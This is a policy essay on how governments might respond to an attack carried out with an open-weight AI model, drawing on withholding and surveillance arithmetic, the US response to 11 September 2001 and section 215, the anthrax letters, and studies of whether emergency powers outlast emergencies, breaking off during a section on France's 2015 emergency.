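In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of the defenders. It would also hold back nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get one.

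These waiting times are assumptions, and Commey finds that any of four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, can be the best depending on the inputs. A ban after release would probably be less effective against skilled attackers than it is in the model, because they could use copies already in circulation.

### The last 1 per cent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people hold a dangerous model, and that a measure reaches 99 per cent of them by making them delete it or preventing them from running it, leaving 1,000 holders. Suppose also that ten of the original holders want to use the model for an attack that one person could carry out alone. If the measure is equally likely to reach any holder, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

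| Share of holders reached | Holders remaining | Chance that at least one of the ten attackers remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 65% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1% |

Officials would have a strong reason to go from 99 to 99.9 per cent, because it would cut the risk by nine-tenths. But orders to websites and cloud companies would not have reached the remaining holders, so officials would have to search among the general public to find another 900 of them. A threat from a single attacker therefore pushes policy towards monitoring people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case for preventive policing on this kind of threat.

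The table also understates the chance that an attacker escapes, because attackers have more reason to hide than other holders. If each of the ten attackers had a 20 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 89 per cent, even if the measure reached 99 per cent of all holders. Monitoring would also produce false suspects. A system that flagged all ten attackers and 1 per cent of the other holders would give police about 1,010 suspects, about 1,000 of them harmless.

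The result is very different if the attack needs a cluster of 1,000 advanced chips and only 200 facilities in the world have one. The thousand remaining holders of the weights couldn't carry out the attack without access to one of those facilities, because linking their home computers would be far too slow. Inspectors could watch 200 large buildings with known owners without needing to know who had downloaded the weights.

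### Whether surveillance is the only choice left

The argument that the government must watch everyone who might have a copy of the model works only if having a copy is enough to cause the damage.

Suppose that in the invented example, suppliers' checks on materials stop half of the attackers who still have the model. The chance that at least one gets through falls from about 10 per cent to 5. Officials would have to reach 99.5 per cent of holders to get the same result by searching for people. The checks help less against attackers who are good at hiding. If each attacker has a 20 per cent chance of escaping the search, the checks reduce the risk only from 89 to 65 per cent, and they would need to stop nine in ten attackers to bring it below 20 per cent. People who can evade one control may also be better at evading the other.

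Defenders against cyberattacks can remove the weaknesses that attackers need. Uren reported in July that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. People had probably found them with AI tools. Installing the fixes protects an organisation from anyone who tries to exploit these vulnerabilities, including attackers the police have never heard of. But many organisations take months to install fixes, and some old equipment never gets them.

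High hardware costs also help, but only for a while. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In a few years, a desktop computer could run a model as capable as one that needs 20 rented chips today. Governments that rely on cloud companies to watch for dangerous models will probably lose some of this control.

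Governments therefore have options other than surveillance against most attacks that need a large cluster or unusual materials. The claim that only surveillance is left is more persuasive when a lone hacker uses a small model against a target that can't fix its systems quickly. Even then, watching everyone who has the model might not identify the hacker in time. Surveillance may appeal to officials mainly because they can order it within days, while better defences take longer and are harder to announce as a response to the attack.

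### How controls could fall on closed developers

Officials who can't control an open foreign model might instead tighten control over American closed models, because developers can switch those off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Government oversight already falls more heavily on closed models. MacCarthy writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly not affect them either, because they can't have a kill switch, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese company over the distillation allegations.

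The dispute over Chinese models has also affected customers of closed models. In October, Anthropic said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected to suspected distillation, and it stopped users from editing their conversation history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning. It said its detection system had a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent but acknowledged that the measures could disrupt legitimate users. The case shows that a company's response to copying by other companies can restrict its own customers, but it is not evidence of what a government would do, because Anthropic was protecting its own product.

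No government has yet responded to an attack with an open foreign model by tightening control over closed developers at home. Officials issued the order against Fable because they were worried about Fable itself, so it is not an example. Closed developers may also face more rules because their models are more capable, or because supporters of open weights lobbied well. In the July debate over Kimi K3, officials aimed their proposals mostly at Chinese companies, not closed American ones.

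An attack using an open model could still lead fairly easily to controls on closed ones. If investigators found that the developer had trained the open model on an American model's outputs, officials could require every closed provider to verify its customers and keep records of their requests. They could present this as a way to prevent the next dangerous open model. The rule would not affect the copy the attackers used, but it would give the government a way to learn what hundreds of millions of people asked their chatbots.

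Some of those people would probably move to open models on their own machines. Gomes argues that restrictions tend to push AI use into less visible places. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. An office rule is much weaker than a criminal law, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people would defy a ban. But running an open model at home is legal now, and people who only wanted privacy would be hard to tell apart from people with something to hide.

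## What the United States did after 11 September 2001

Nineteen hijackers killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Over the next 15 months, the US government went to war, widened its surveillance of the public, took over airport security and created a large new department, Homeland Security. Official records document this response unusually fully, which makes it a good case for studying how quickly a government can gain powers after an attack and how far those powers reach beyond the attackers.

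### The laws and the votes

President George W. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September. The declaration didn't need a vote, and its main practical effect was to let him call up military reservists. Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force the same day. The White House had asked for authority to "deter and pre-empt" future terrorism in general, but Congress authorised force only against the nations, organisations and people behind the attacks and anyone who had harboured them.

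| Measure | Date | Final votes | What existed before the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | Declared 14 September 2001 | None needed | The law on emergencies dated from 1976 |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | Signed 18 September 2001 | House 420–1, Senate 98–0 | Nothing comparable |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Signed 26 October 2001 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | Officials had sought many of its powers for years |
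| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Signed 19 November 2001 | House 410–9, Senate by voice vote | Regulators planned to certify private screening companies |
| Homeland Security Act | Signed 25 November 2002 | House 299–121, Senate 90–9 | A commission had proposed a similar agency |

The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks, partly because the Justice Department had already wanted much of what was in it. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress left that proposal out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, but relaxed the rules for criminal cases in 1998. The PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence cases.

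Congress negotiated some limits even in those few weeks. Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely without charge, and Congress instead generally gave him seven days to charge or begin deporting them. It also set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. But the House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, and House leaders replaced it with one closer to the Senate's on the morning of the vote.

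The Department of Homeland Security took much longer, although it too had been proposed before the attacks. The Hart–Rudman Commission, a panel on national security, had called for a homeland security agency in early 2001, and a congressman introduced a bill that March. The existing proposal evidently saved little time, because Bush resisted a new department until June 2002. Congress then spent months arguing about the employment rights of the department's staff before merging 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees.

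Bush had also secretly authorised a surveillance programme without a vote in Congress on 4 October 2001, three weeks before he signed the PATRIOT Act.

### The takeover of airport screening

Airlines had been responsible for screening passengers since 1973, and they hired security companies to do it cheaply. Congress's auditors found that annual turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent in 1998–99. There was therefore a strong case for better screeners, but they might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry short knives.

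The Senate voted 100–0 to make airport screeners federal employees. The House rejected that bill, 218–214, and passed one that would have let the government keep using contractors under federal supervision. Under the compromise, federal employees took over screening at all but five airports, and airports with federal screeners could apply to return to contractors after a few years. The new Transportation Security Administration hired more than 50,000 screeners and met its November 2002 deadline. About 20 airports, including San Francisco's, later used contractors.

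The government nationalized a service, airport screening, by hiring its own staff, and the contractors lost the work. It didn't buy the security companies or take shares in the airlines. Airlines had little reason to object, because screening earned them nothing and exposed them to blame.

An AI company might give up a costly duty, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or checking customers' identities, but it would fight much harder to keep control of its best model. If the government took over customer checks after an attack, it would gain a great deal of information about the public without owning any part of the industry.

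### How section 215 came to cover ordinary phone calls

A 1998 law let the FBI ask a special court for records from four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. The FBI had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act extended the law to "any tangible things" held by anyone and removed the requirement to give specific facts. The FBI then had to say only that it wanted the records for an authorised terrorism or intelligence investigation.

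Critics worried that agents would use section 215 to look up people's library records. The government eventually used it for a much larger telephone records program. *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) reconstructs how this happened. It was published by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan agency that Congress created to review counterterrorism measures.

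From late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. The NSA's only authority for this was a series of orders that President Bush renewed every 30 to 45 days.

In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed a different part of the programme, the interception of international calls and emails. Phone companies grew nervous about handing over records, and reporters at *USA Today* were already investigating. The government wanted a court order compelling the companies to cooperate, so its lawyers turned to section 215.

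In March 2006, Congress required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it sought were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Almost none of the phone calls in the NSA's collection had anything to do with terrorism, but the government's lawyers argued that every record was relevant because the NSA could find unknown terrorists only by searching the whole collection. On 24 May 2006, a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the government's request for the records without a written opinion. Collection continued without a break, and the court renewed its approval about every 90 days.

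The court allowed an analyst to look up a number only if there was reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. But the analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover about a million numbers.

The NSA also broke the rules. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated system was checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard. PCLOB attributed such violations to the programme's size and complexity and found no evidence of bad faith.

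### How secrecy hid the new reading of the law

The text of section 215 was public, but few people knew how the government interpreted it. While Congress debated how to limit the section in late 2005 and early 2006, officials were planning to use it for bulk collection, and nobody mentioned this in the public debate.

Congress extended section 215 again in 2010 and 2011. Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees could see the court's original order. For other members, the executive branch prepared a five-page summary, which they could read only in a secure room and had to leave their notes behind. The summary disclosed that the NSA collected records of "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies, but it gave no legal analysis. In 2011, the House intelligence committee didn't offer the summary to the rest of the House, so many representatives voted without having seen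 it.

The government later argued that Congress had accepted its reading by extending the law. PCLOB rejected this, partly because the court had not yet written an opinion explaining that reading. The first one appeared in August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and almost three months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. Sunset clauses are meant to make legislators reconsider a power, but most legislators could not do so here because they did not know about the programme.

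### What the programme achieved

After Snowden's disclosures, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance powers had contributed. Twelve involved section 215, and PCLOB examined each of these using classified records. In five, the phone records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people already known to the authorities, and in four, they supplied leads quickly in an urgent case (some cases are counted more than once). The records arguably identified one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The board knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped discover or disrupt a plot.

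The investigation of the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which officials often cited to defend the bulk collection of phone records, began when the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The FBI then identified the sender, Najibullah Zazi, with an ordinary demand for records. The bulk phone records only provided supporting information about an accomplice investigators already knew about.

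The board acknowledged that bulk records gave analysts faster results, a longer history and a wider view of a suspect's contacts, but it found little sign that these advantages had produced anything that targeted requests could not have. The programme could still be defended as insurance against rare attacks. If it prevented an attack only once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that it would prevent none in seven years. Given the board's finding, however, this defence needs a plausible emergency in which targeted requests would be too slow, and none of the four urgent cases was one.

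EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reports that all the board's members agreed that the programme had not proved useful for identifying unknown terrorists or plots, but only a majority found that section 215 did not permit it. The majority pointed out that the records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

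The FBI's own use of section 215 also seems to have produced little. *Watchdog Report Shows Wiretap Powers Ineffective* (2016), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, quotes a review by the Justice Department's inspector general in which agents "did not identify any major case developments" from the records they obtained.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk programme went beyond what section 215 allowed. In June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under that section. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those linked to a specific term, such as a phone number. The act also required the government to release significant court opinions, at least in summary. The NSA stopped using the replacement system in 2019 after technical problems. In March 2020, Congress let section 215 expire, which returned the law to its narrower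 1998 form for new investigations.

### What was still in force in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer. It also grew out of the part of Bush's secret programme that intercepted messages. Since 2008, it has let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the targets' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

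Congress has set an expiry date every time it has renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In April 2026, the Trump administration pressed for an 18-month extension without reforms. Members of both parties resisted, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, CBS News reported in *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Congress then approved a six-week extension, which passed the House by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

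The surveillance didn't stop when Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Companies must still comply and are legally protected when they do. The government can therefore continue until March 2027. After that, without a new law, it would generally need a court order for each target. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators suggested that officials draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

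Supporters of section 702 were trying to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who supports the law, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Lawmakers had not settled the matter by 18 November.

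The evidence for section 702 is stronger than the evidence for bulk phone records. Officials credit it with the interception that exposed Zazi, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) says it has saved lives. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure measures how much the agencies use the power, but not what they would miss without it.

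Rules can also reduce how often a power is used without abolishing it. FBI searches for Americans' communications in the section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, as the FBI tightened its procedures and Congress wrote them into law. Searches rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which the official statistics described as a slight increase.

The emergency declared on 14 September 2001 also continued. President Trump extended it for another year, to its twenty-fifth anniversary in September 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*, 2025). He also renewed a second emergency, which Bush had declared on 23 September 2001 to freeze the property of terrorists and their supporters (Trump, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Persons Who Commit*, 2025). The 2001 authorization of force remained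 in effect, although Congress repealed its 2002 counterpart for Iraq in December 2025.

### The anthrax letters

A week after the hijackings, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations. In October, the same person sent a more refined powder to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

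An aide opened the letter to Daschle on 15 October, and staff on Capitol Hill received antibiotics promptly. Officials didn't yet realise that spores could escape from a sealed envelope, so the postal centre that had handled the letter stayed open for six more days. Both postal workers who died had worked there. One Senate office building closed for three months.

Both chambers had passed versions of the PATRIOT Act by 12 October, before the aide opened the anthrax letter to Daschle. The Senate vote was 96–1 and the House vote was 337–79. Support for the final act was only slightly higher, so the votes give little support to the idea that the letters drove it through Congress, even though they were addressed to Daschle, who led the Senate, and Leahy, who was negotiating the bill.

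The anthrax letters praised Allah and threatened America and Israel, which made a foreign or Islamist attacker seem likely. In late October, ABC News reported that the powder contained bentonite, an additive it linked to Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied this, and later tests found no bentonite. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used widely, and on 9 November the FBI described its likely suspect as a lone man inside the United States. Secretary of State Colin Powell still used the letters in the case for invading Iraq. At the United Nations in February 2003, he held up a small vial and reminded his audience how little anthrax had closed the Senate building.

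The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom Ashcroft publicly called a "person of interest". The government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then focused on Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

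No court tested that conclusion. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the attack material having come from a flask of spores in Ivins's care, but could not by itself prove it. The evidence that the material came from an American biodefence programme is stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent it.

### More laboratories and more people with access

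The government responded to the anthrax letters by spending much more on biodefence. The civilian budget rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and Congress promised drug companies $5.6 billion to develop treatments and vaccines. Universities and agencies built laboratories to do the work. Congress's auditors counted 415 registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008.

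Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that this expansion gave more people the means to carry out the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. By 2008, almost 15,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous agents. Nobody knows how many had access in 2001, because laboratories then had to register only if they transferred such agents, but such rapid building very likely increased the number.

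Giving more people access doesn't necessarily increase the danger. New laws in 2001 and 2002 required background checks, barred some people from handling the agents and made laboratories register what they held. If the number of people with access tripled but checks halved the risk from each person, the total risk would still rise by half. If checks cut the risk from each person by three-quarters, the total would fall by a quarter. Nobody has good enough data to tell whether the total risk rose or fell. Ivins was a respected scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick for decades, so his case casts doubt on how well background checks work.

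The evidence on accidents is clearer. In 2015, the Defense Department admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade in samples it believed were dead. The samples, shipped mainly to help develop defences, had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Ebright's argument is therefore convincing about access and accidents, but his claim about the chance of another deliberate attack is unproven. A government could repeat this mistake with AI if it responded to an attack by giving models without safeguards to many more researchers and contractors to study how to stop another attack.

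### What would carry over to an attack with an open model

The FBI published the hijackers' names within three days, and al-Qaeda was already a known enemy, so Congress could authorise force against those responsible and be fairly sure who they were. After an attack with an open model, investigators might know which model the attackers used long before they knew who the attackers were. In that case, the anthrax letters may be the better guide. Congress responded to them mainly with money and laboratory rules, and it didn't authorise a war over the letters themselves.

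If the model were Chinese, officials might treat its developer as the enemy instead. The force authorization would fit poorly because it covers only the 2001 attacks. Bush's second emergency could be more useful, because his order also allowed sanctions against foreigners who gave terrorists "technological support". The developer could reply that it had published the weights for everyone and supported nobody in particular. But as long as presidents keep renewing that emergency, officials could try to impose sanctions without declaring a new one.

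Having plans ready would also be an advantage in an AI crisis. The measures that passed fastest in 2001 were a very briefly worded grant of authority and a collection of powers that officials already wanted. The AI measures that officials have already drafted mostly concern developers and Chinese companies. That is only slightly reassuring for people who use open models, because the phone records programme wasn't in any public draft.

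The biggest difference is what the public would have to give up. After 2001, Americans kept flying and using their phones, though airport queues got longer and most people didn't know that the NSA had their phone records. A ban on open weights would take away software that many firms and citizens already use, and they would notice at once. The American precedent is therefore more relevant to monitoring AI than to banning open weights.

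But the NSA needed only a few phone companies to cooperate, and they already kept the records it wanted. For models that run on private machines, the nearest equivalents to those records are the logs of download sites and cloud providers. The argument from 2006 would apply easily to these logs, with every download treated as relevant because nobody knows which downloader is dangerous.

The USA FREEDOM Act and the expiry of section 215 are now obstacles to that argument. A president would need a new law, or would have to act in secret and hope to defend the decision later, as Bush did. Companies that would fight a ban on open models might not fight an order for their logs, especially if it came with legal immunity like the kind Congress gave phone companies in 2008. Their customers would have more reason to object, but they wouldn't know about a secret order.

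## Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

Some of the powers the US government gained after 2001, such as section 215, are gone, but the president still renewed the emergency itself in 2025. The best-known argument that such powers tend to stay is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), where the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew suddenly in each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank only part of the way back afterwards.

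### What the ratchet hypothesis predicts

Higgs compared government after a crisis with what it would have been without the crisis. Suppose a government has 100 surveillance powers and adds two a year in quiet times, and so would have 120 after ten years. A crisis adds 30 more at once, and legislators later repeal some of them. Having 130 powers after the ten years would fit Higgs's hypothesis, but having 120 would count against it, even though the government would have 20 more than it started with. The hypothesis also requires the gap to last indefinitely, or at least until the next crisis.

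A return to the old trend would therefore refute the ratchet hypothesis. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the crisis, so they have to estimate it from earlier years or from similar countries that had no crisis. After an attack with an open-weight model, they could make a fair test by comparing the government's powers over AI ten years later with those of similar governments that had suffered no attack. If all of those governments also had licensing laws by then, the attacked country's law would not be evidence of a ratchet.

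Higgs was more interested in the scope of government authority than in spending. Hiring more soldiers at market wages raises spending, but drafting them gives the government a new kind of control over people. He thought governments prefer the draft partly because it hides costs. Voters notice a tax bill and turn against a policy as its visible costs rise, so officials can keep the policy going longer by taking what they need instead of paying for it.

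Higgs defends a fairly narrow version of the claim in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. It covers the United States since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, and he complains about economists who think one foreign exception disproves it. He also counts changes in people's beliefs and careers as legacies of a crisis, such as the generation of officials who acquired a taste for power during the Second World War. That may be good history, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost anything those officials did later could count as support. Laws are easier to check, such as New York City's rent controls, which date from the same war according to Econlib.

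The economist Tyler Cowen, whose critique Econlib (2014) quotes, thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. This is a good objection to the idea that crises explain big government in general, but a weaker one to a claim about emergency powers, since Sweden's government grew mainly by providing welfare.

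### Whether there is a mechanism

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory, arguing that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise in an emergency and then stops it from falling. They also find it implausible that people would agree to emergency measures without foreseeing that they would be stuck with them, as the theory requires. They think technology and demographic change explain the long rise of executive power better than emergencies do, and they point out that individual rights have also expanded over time.

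Posner and Vermeule argue that governments mostly adjust sensibly, taking more power when danger rises and giving it up when danger falls. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would choose to give them. Mark Tushnet warned that the new possibilities an upheaval creates could be bad ones. In their reply, *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule add that an upheaval can also free a government from a bad status quo.

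*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* (2018), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, offers a plausible explanation for why emergency powers persist. Agencies and companies that benefit from a new power can use their privileged access to information and politicians to defend it. And where many people can block a change in the law, a shock such as a terrorist attack creates a rare opportunity to pass one, but no comparable shock helps those who later want to repeal it.

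An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a law needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president, and that after an attack each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a new power. The power then has about a 73 per cent chance of passing. Five years later the public is calmer, and each has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to repeal it. The chance of repeal is only about 12 per cent, even though none of them leans towards keeping the power. An expiry date reverses the advantage, because the power's supporters then need all three to agree to renew it. The effect doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, which answers part of Posner and Vermeule's objection.

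Politicians also risk more by ending an emergency too early than by ending it too late. A president may lose office for ending an emergency a week before an attack, but will probably face few consequences for keeping one going for an unnecessary year.

Posner and Vermeule are right, though, that persistence alone doesn't show a mistake. Airport screening has lasted because people still want to blow up aircraft. They are also right that the law sometimes becomes more permissive. Democratic Audit's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (2019) reports that Canada, New Zealand and Britain loosened their sedition laws more often than they tightened them, and that legal constraints had already begun to tighten notably before 2001.

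### States of emergency in many countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), the largest comparison of emergencies and democracy, covered 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The figure was 59 per cent in an earlier version, which Lührmann and Rooney described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). For that version, they used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, and controlled for economic development and inequality.

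The change from 59 to 75 per cent suggests that the size of the effect depends on choices about data and method, though the risk rises in both versions. The absolute risk may also be small. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent. Lührmann and Rooney measured the health of democracy, so their estimate doesn't show how long particular powers lasted.

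V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from the institute that collects these ratings, cites their work as showing that leaders often keep emergency provisions after the situation has improved. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. Hungary ended that emergency in June, but the government later declared others, over the pandemic again and then over the war in Ukraine. Checking only whether each emergency ended would miss this persistence. But the pandemic also shows how much choice governments have, since only about half the world's states declared an emergency in the first half of 2020, although they all faced the same virus.

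Terrorism has a similar but less uniform effect. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected declarations to be unpopular. Countries already under an emergency suffered more attacks, which could mean that emergencies work badly or that governments keep them in place where they expect more violence.

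Most of the changes after 2001 came through ordinary legislation. *Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio 2011) records which of 30 possible measures each of 20 Western democracies had adopted by 2008. All 20 tightened their laws. Britain and the United States adopted the full range, while the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Switzerland were much more reluctant to restrict rights.

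Neumayer, Plümper and Epifanio (2014), in *The “Peer-Effect” in Counterterrorist Policies*, used the same data to study why countries differed. They grouped countries by how likely international terrorists were to target their citizens, and found that governments responded to the laws of others in their group. When the level of restrictions among a country's peers rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the predicted number in that country rose by about seven. Whether left-wing or right-wing parties were in government made no significant difference. The researchers think governments were afraid of becoming the softest target, but they could not fully separate this from governments learning from each other.

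A count of laws gives biometric passports the same weight as detention without charge, and it leaves out how often officials use each power. The data also stop in 2008, too early to show which measures lasted. But the peer effect matters for AI, because if one government restricted open models after an attack, governments of countries that had not been attacked might copy it.

### Leaders who were already seizing power

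All these comparisons have the same weakness. A leader who wants to dismantle democracy has more reason than other leaders to declare an emergency, and might have dismantled it without one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 democracies, 200 have such a leader. Half of these leaders declare an emergency, compared with one in eight of the others. Emergencies have no effect in this example, and democracy erodes in 20 per cent of the countries whose leader wants to dismantle it and 2 per cent of the rest.

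| | Democracies | Number that erode | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| No emergency | 800 | 34 | 4% |

Erosion is more than two and a half times as common under an emergency, even though the emergencies are assumed not to cause any of it. That is a bigger difference than Lührmann and Rooney found. Their controls for wealth and inequality would not remove it, because neither measures a leader's intentions.

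Huq doubts that emergency powers themselves do much to destroy democracies. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend civil liberties, but they already meant to suppress their opponents and may have set the fire themselves. In Turkey, President Erdoğan had carried out smaller purges before the failed coup of 2016, but the emergency he declared afterwards let him rule by decree, and his government dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs. He might have wanted to dismiss them anyway, but it would have been much harder without the decrees.

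Studying natural disasters partly avoids the problem, because a leader can't cause an earthquake. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffered more after disasters in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Disasters of the same severity also killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They suspect that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries don't get their constitutions at random, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

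Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* covers only consolidated democracies, from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over man-made events at home were linked to democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This is consistent with leaders' motives mattering more than their legal powers, though man-made crises may also be a sign that a country is already in political trouble. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

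The evidence as a whole makes it likely that emergencies help leaders who already want more power, but it doesn't show that emergencies make other leaders want it. The effect of an AI attack on a democracy could therefore depend heavily on who was in office at the time.

### Japan and Norway

Japan's government did not declare an emergency after Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack of March 1995, which injured thousands of people. Police raided the cult's buildings two days later and arrested its leader in May. In October a court stripped the cult of its legal status as a religious organisation.

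The government then tried to ban Aum altogether under a 1952 law against subversion. An independent commission had to approve the ban, and in January 1997 it refused because it didn't think the weakened cult was likely enough to attack again. Lawyers and civil liberties groups had opposed the ban, partly because the pre-war state had used similar laws against religious and political dissenters.

In 1999, however, parliament passed a law that let officials monitor and inspect groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. The commission was still renewing the surveillance of Aum's successors in 2024. This power outlasted the emergency by decades, but it applied to a few small groups, not the Japanese public.

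In Norway, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people on 22 July 2011 with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp on Utøya. The prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, promised to respond with more openness and democracy. An ordinary court tried Breivik, and an independent commission mostly blamed the police and other authorities for failing to carry out plans they already had. Parliament did extend the criminal law in 2013 to cover a lone person preparing a terrorist attack.

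Norway's parliament later approved the bulk collection of data crossing the country's borders, but it did so in 2020, when there had been no recent attack of similar size. Posner and Vermeule could cite this as an example of technology, rather than an emergency, expanding the state's powers.

### France's emergency of 2015 to 2017

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, under a law from the Algerian War. The declaration allowed the police to search homes without a judge's approval and the interior minister to place people under house arrest. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Within weeks, officials had used these powers to put about two dozen environmental activists, who had nothing to do with the attacks, under house arrest during the Paris climate summit.

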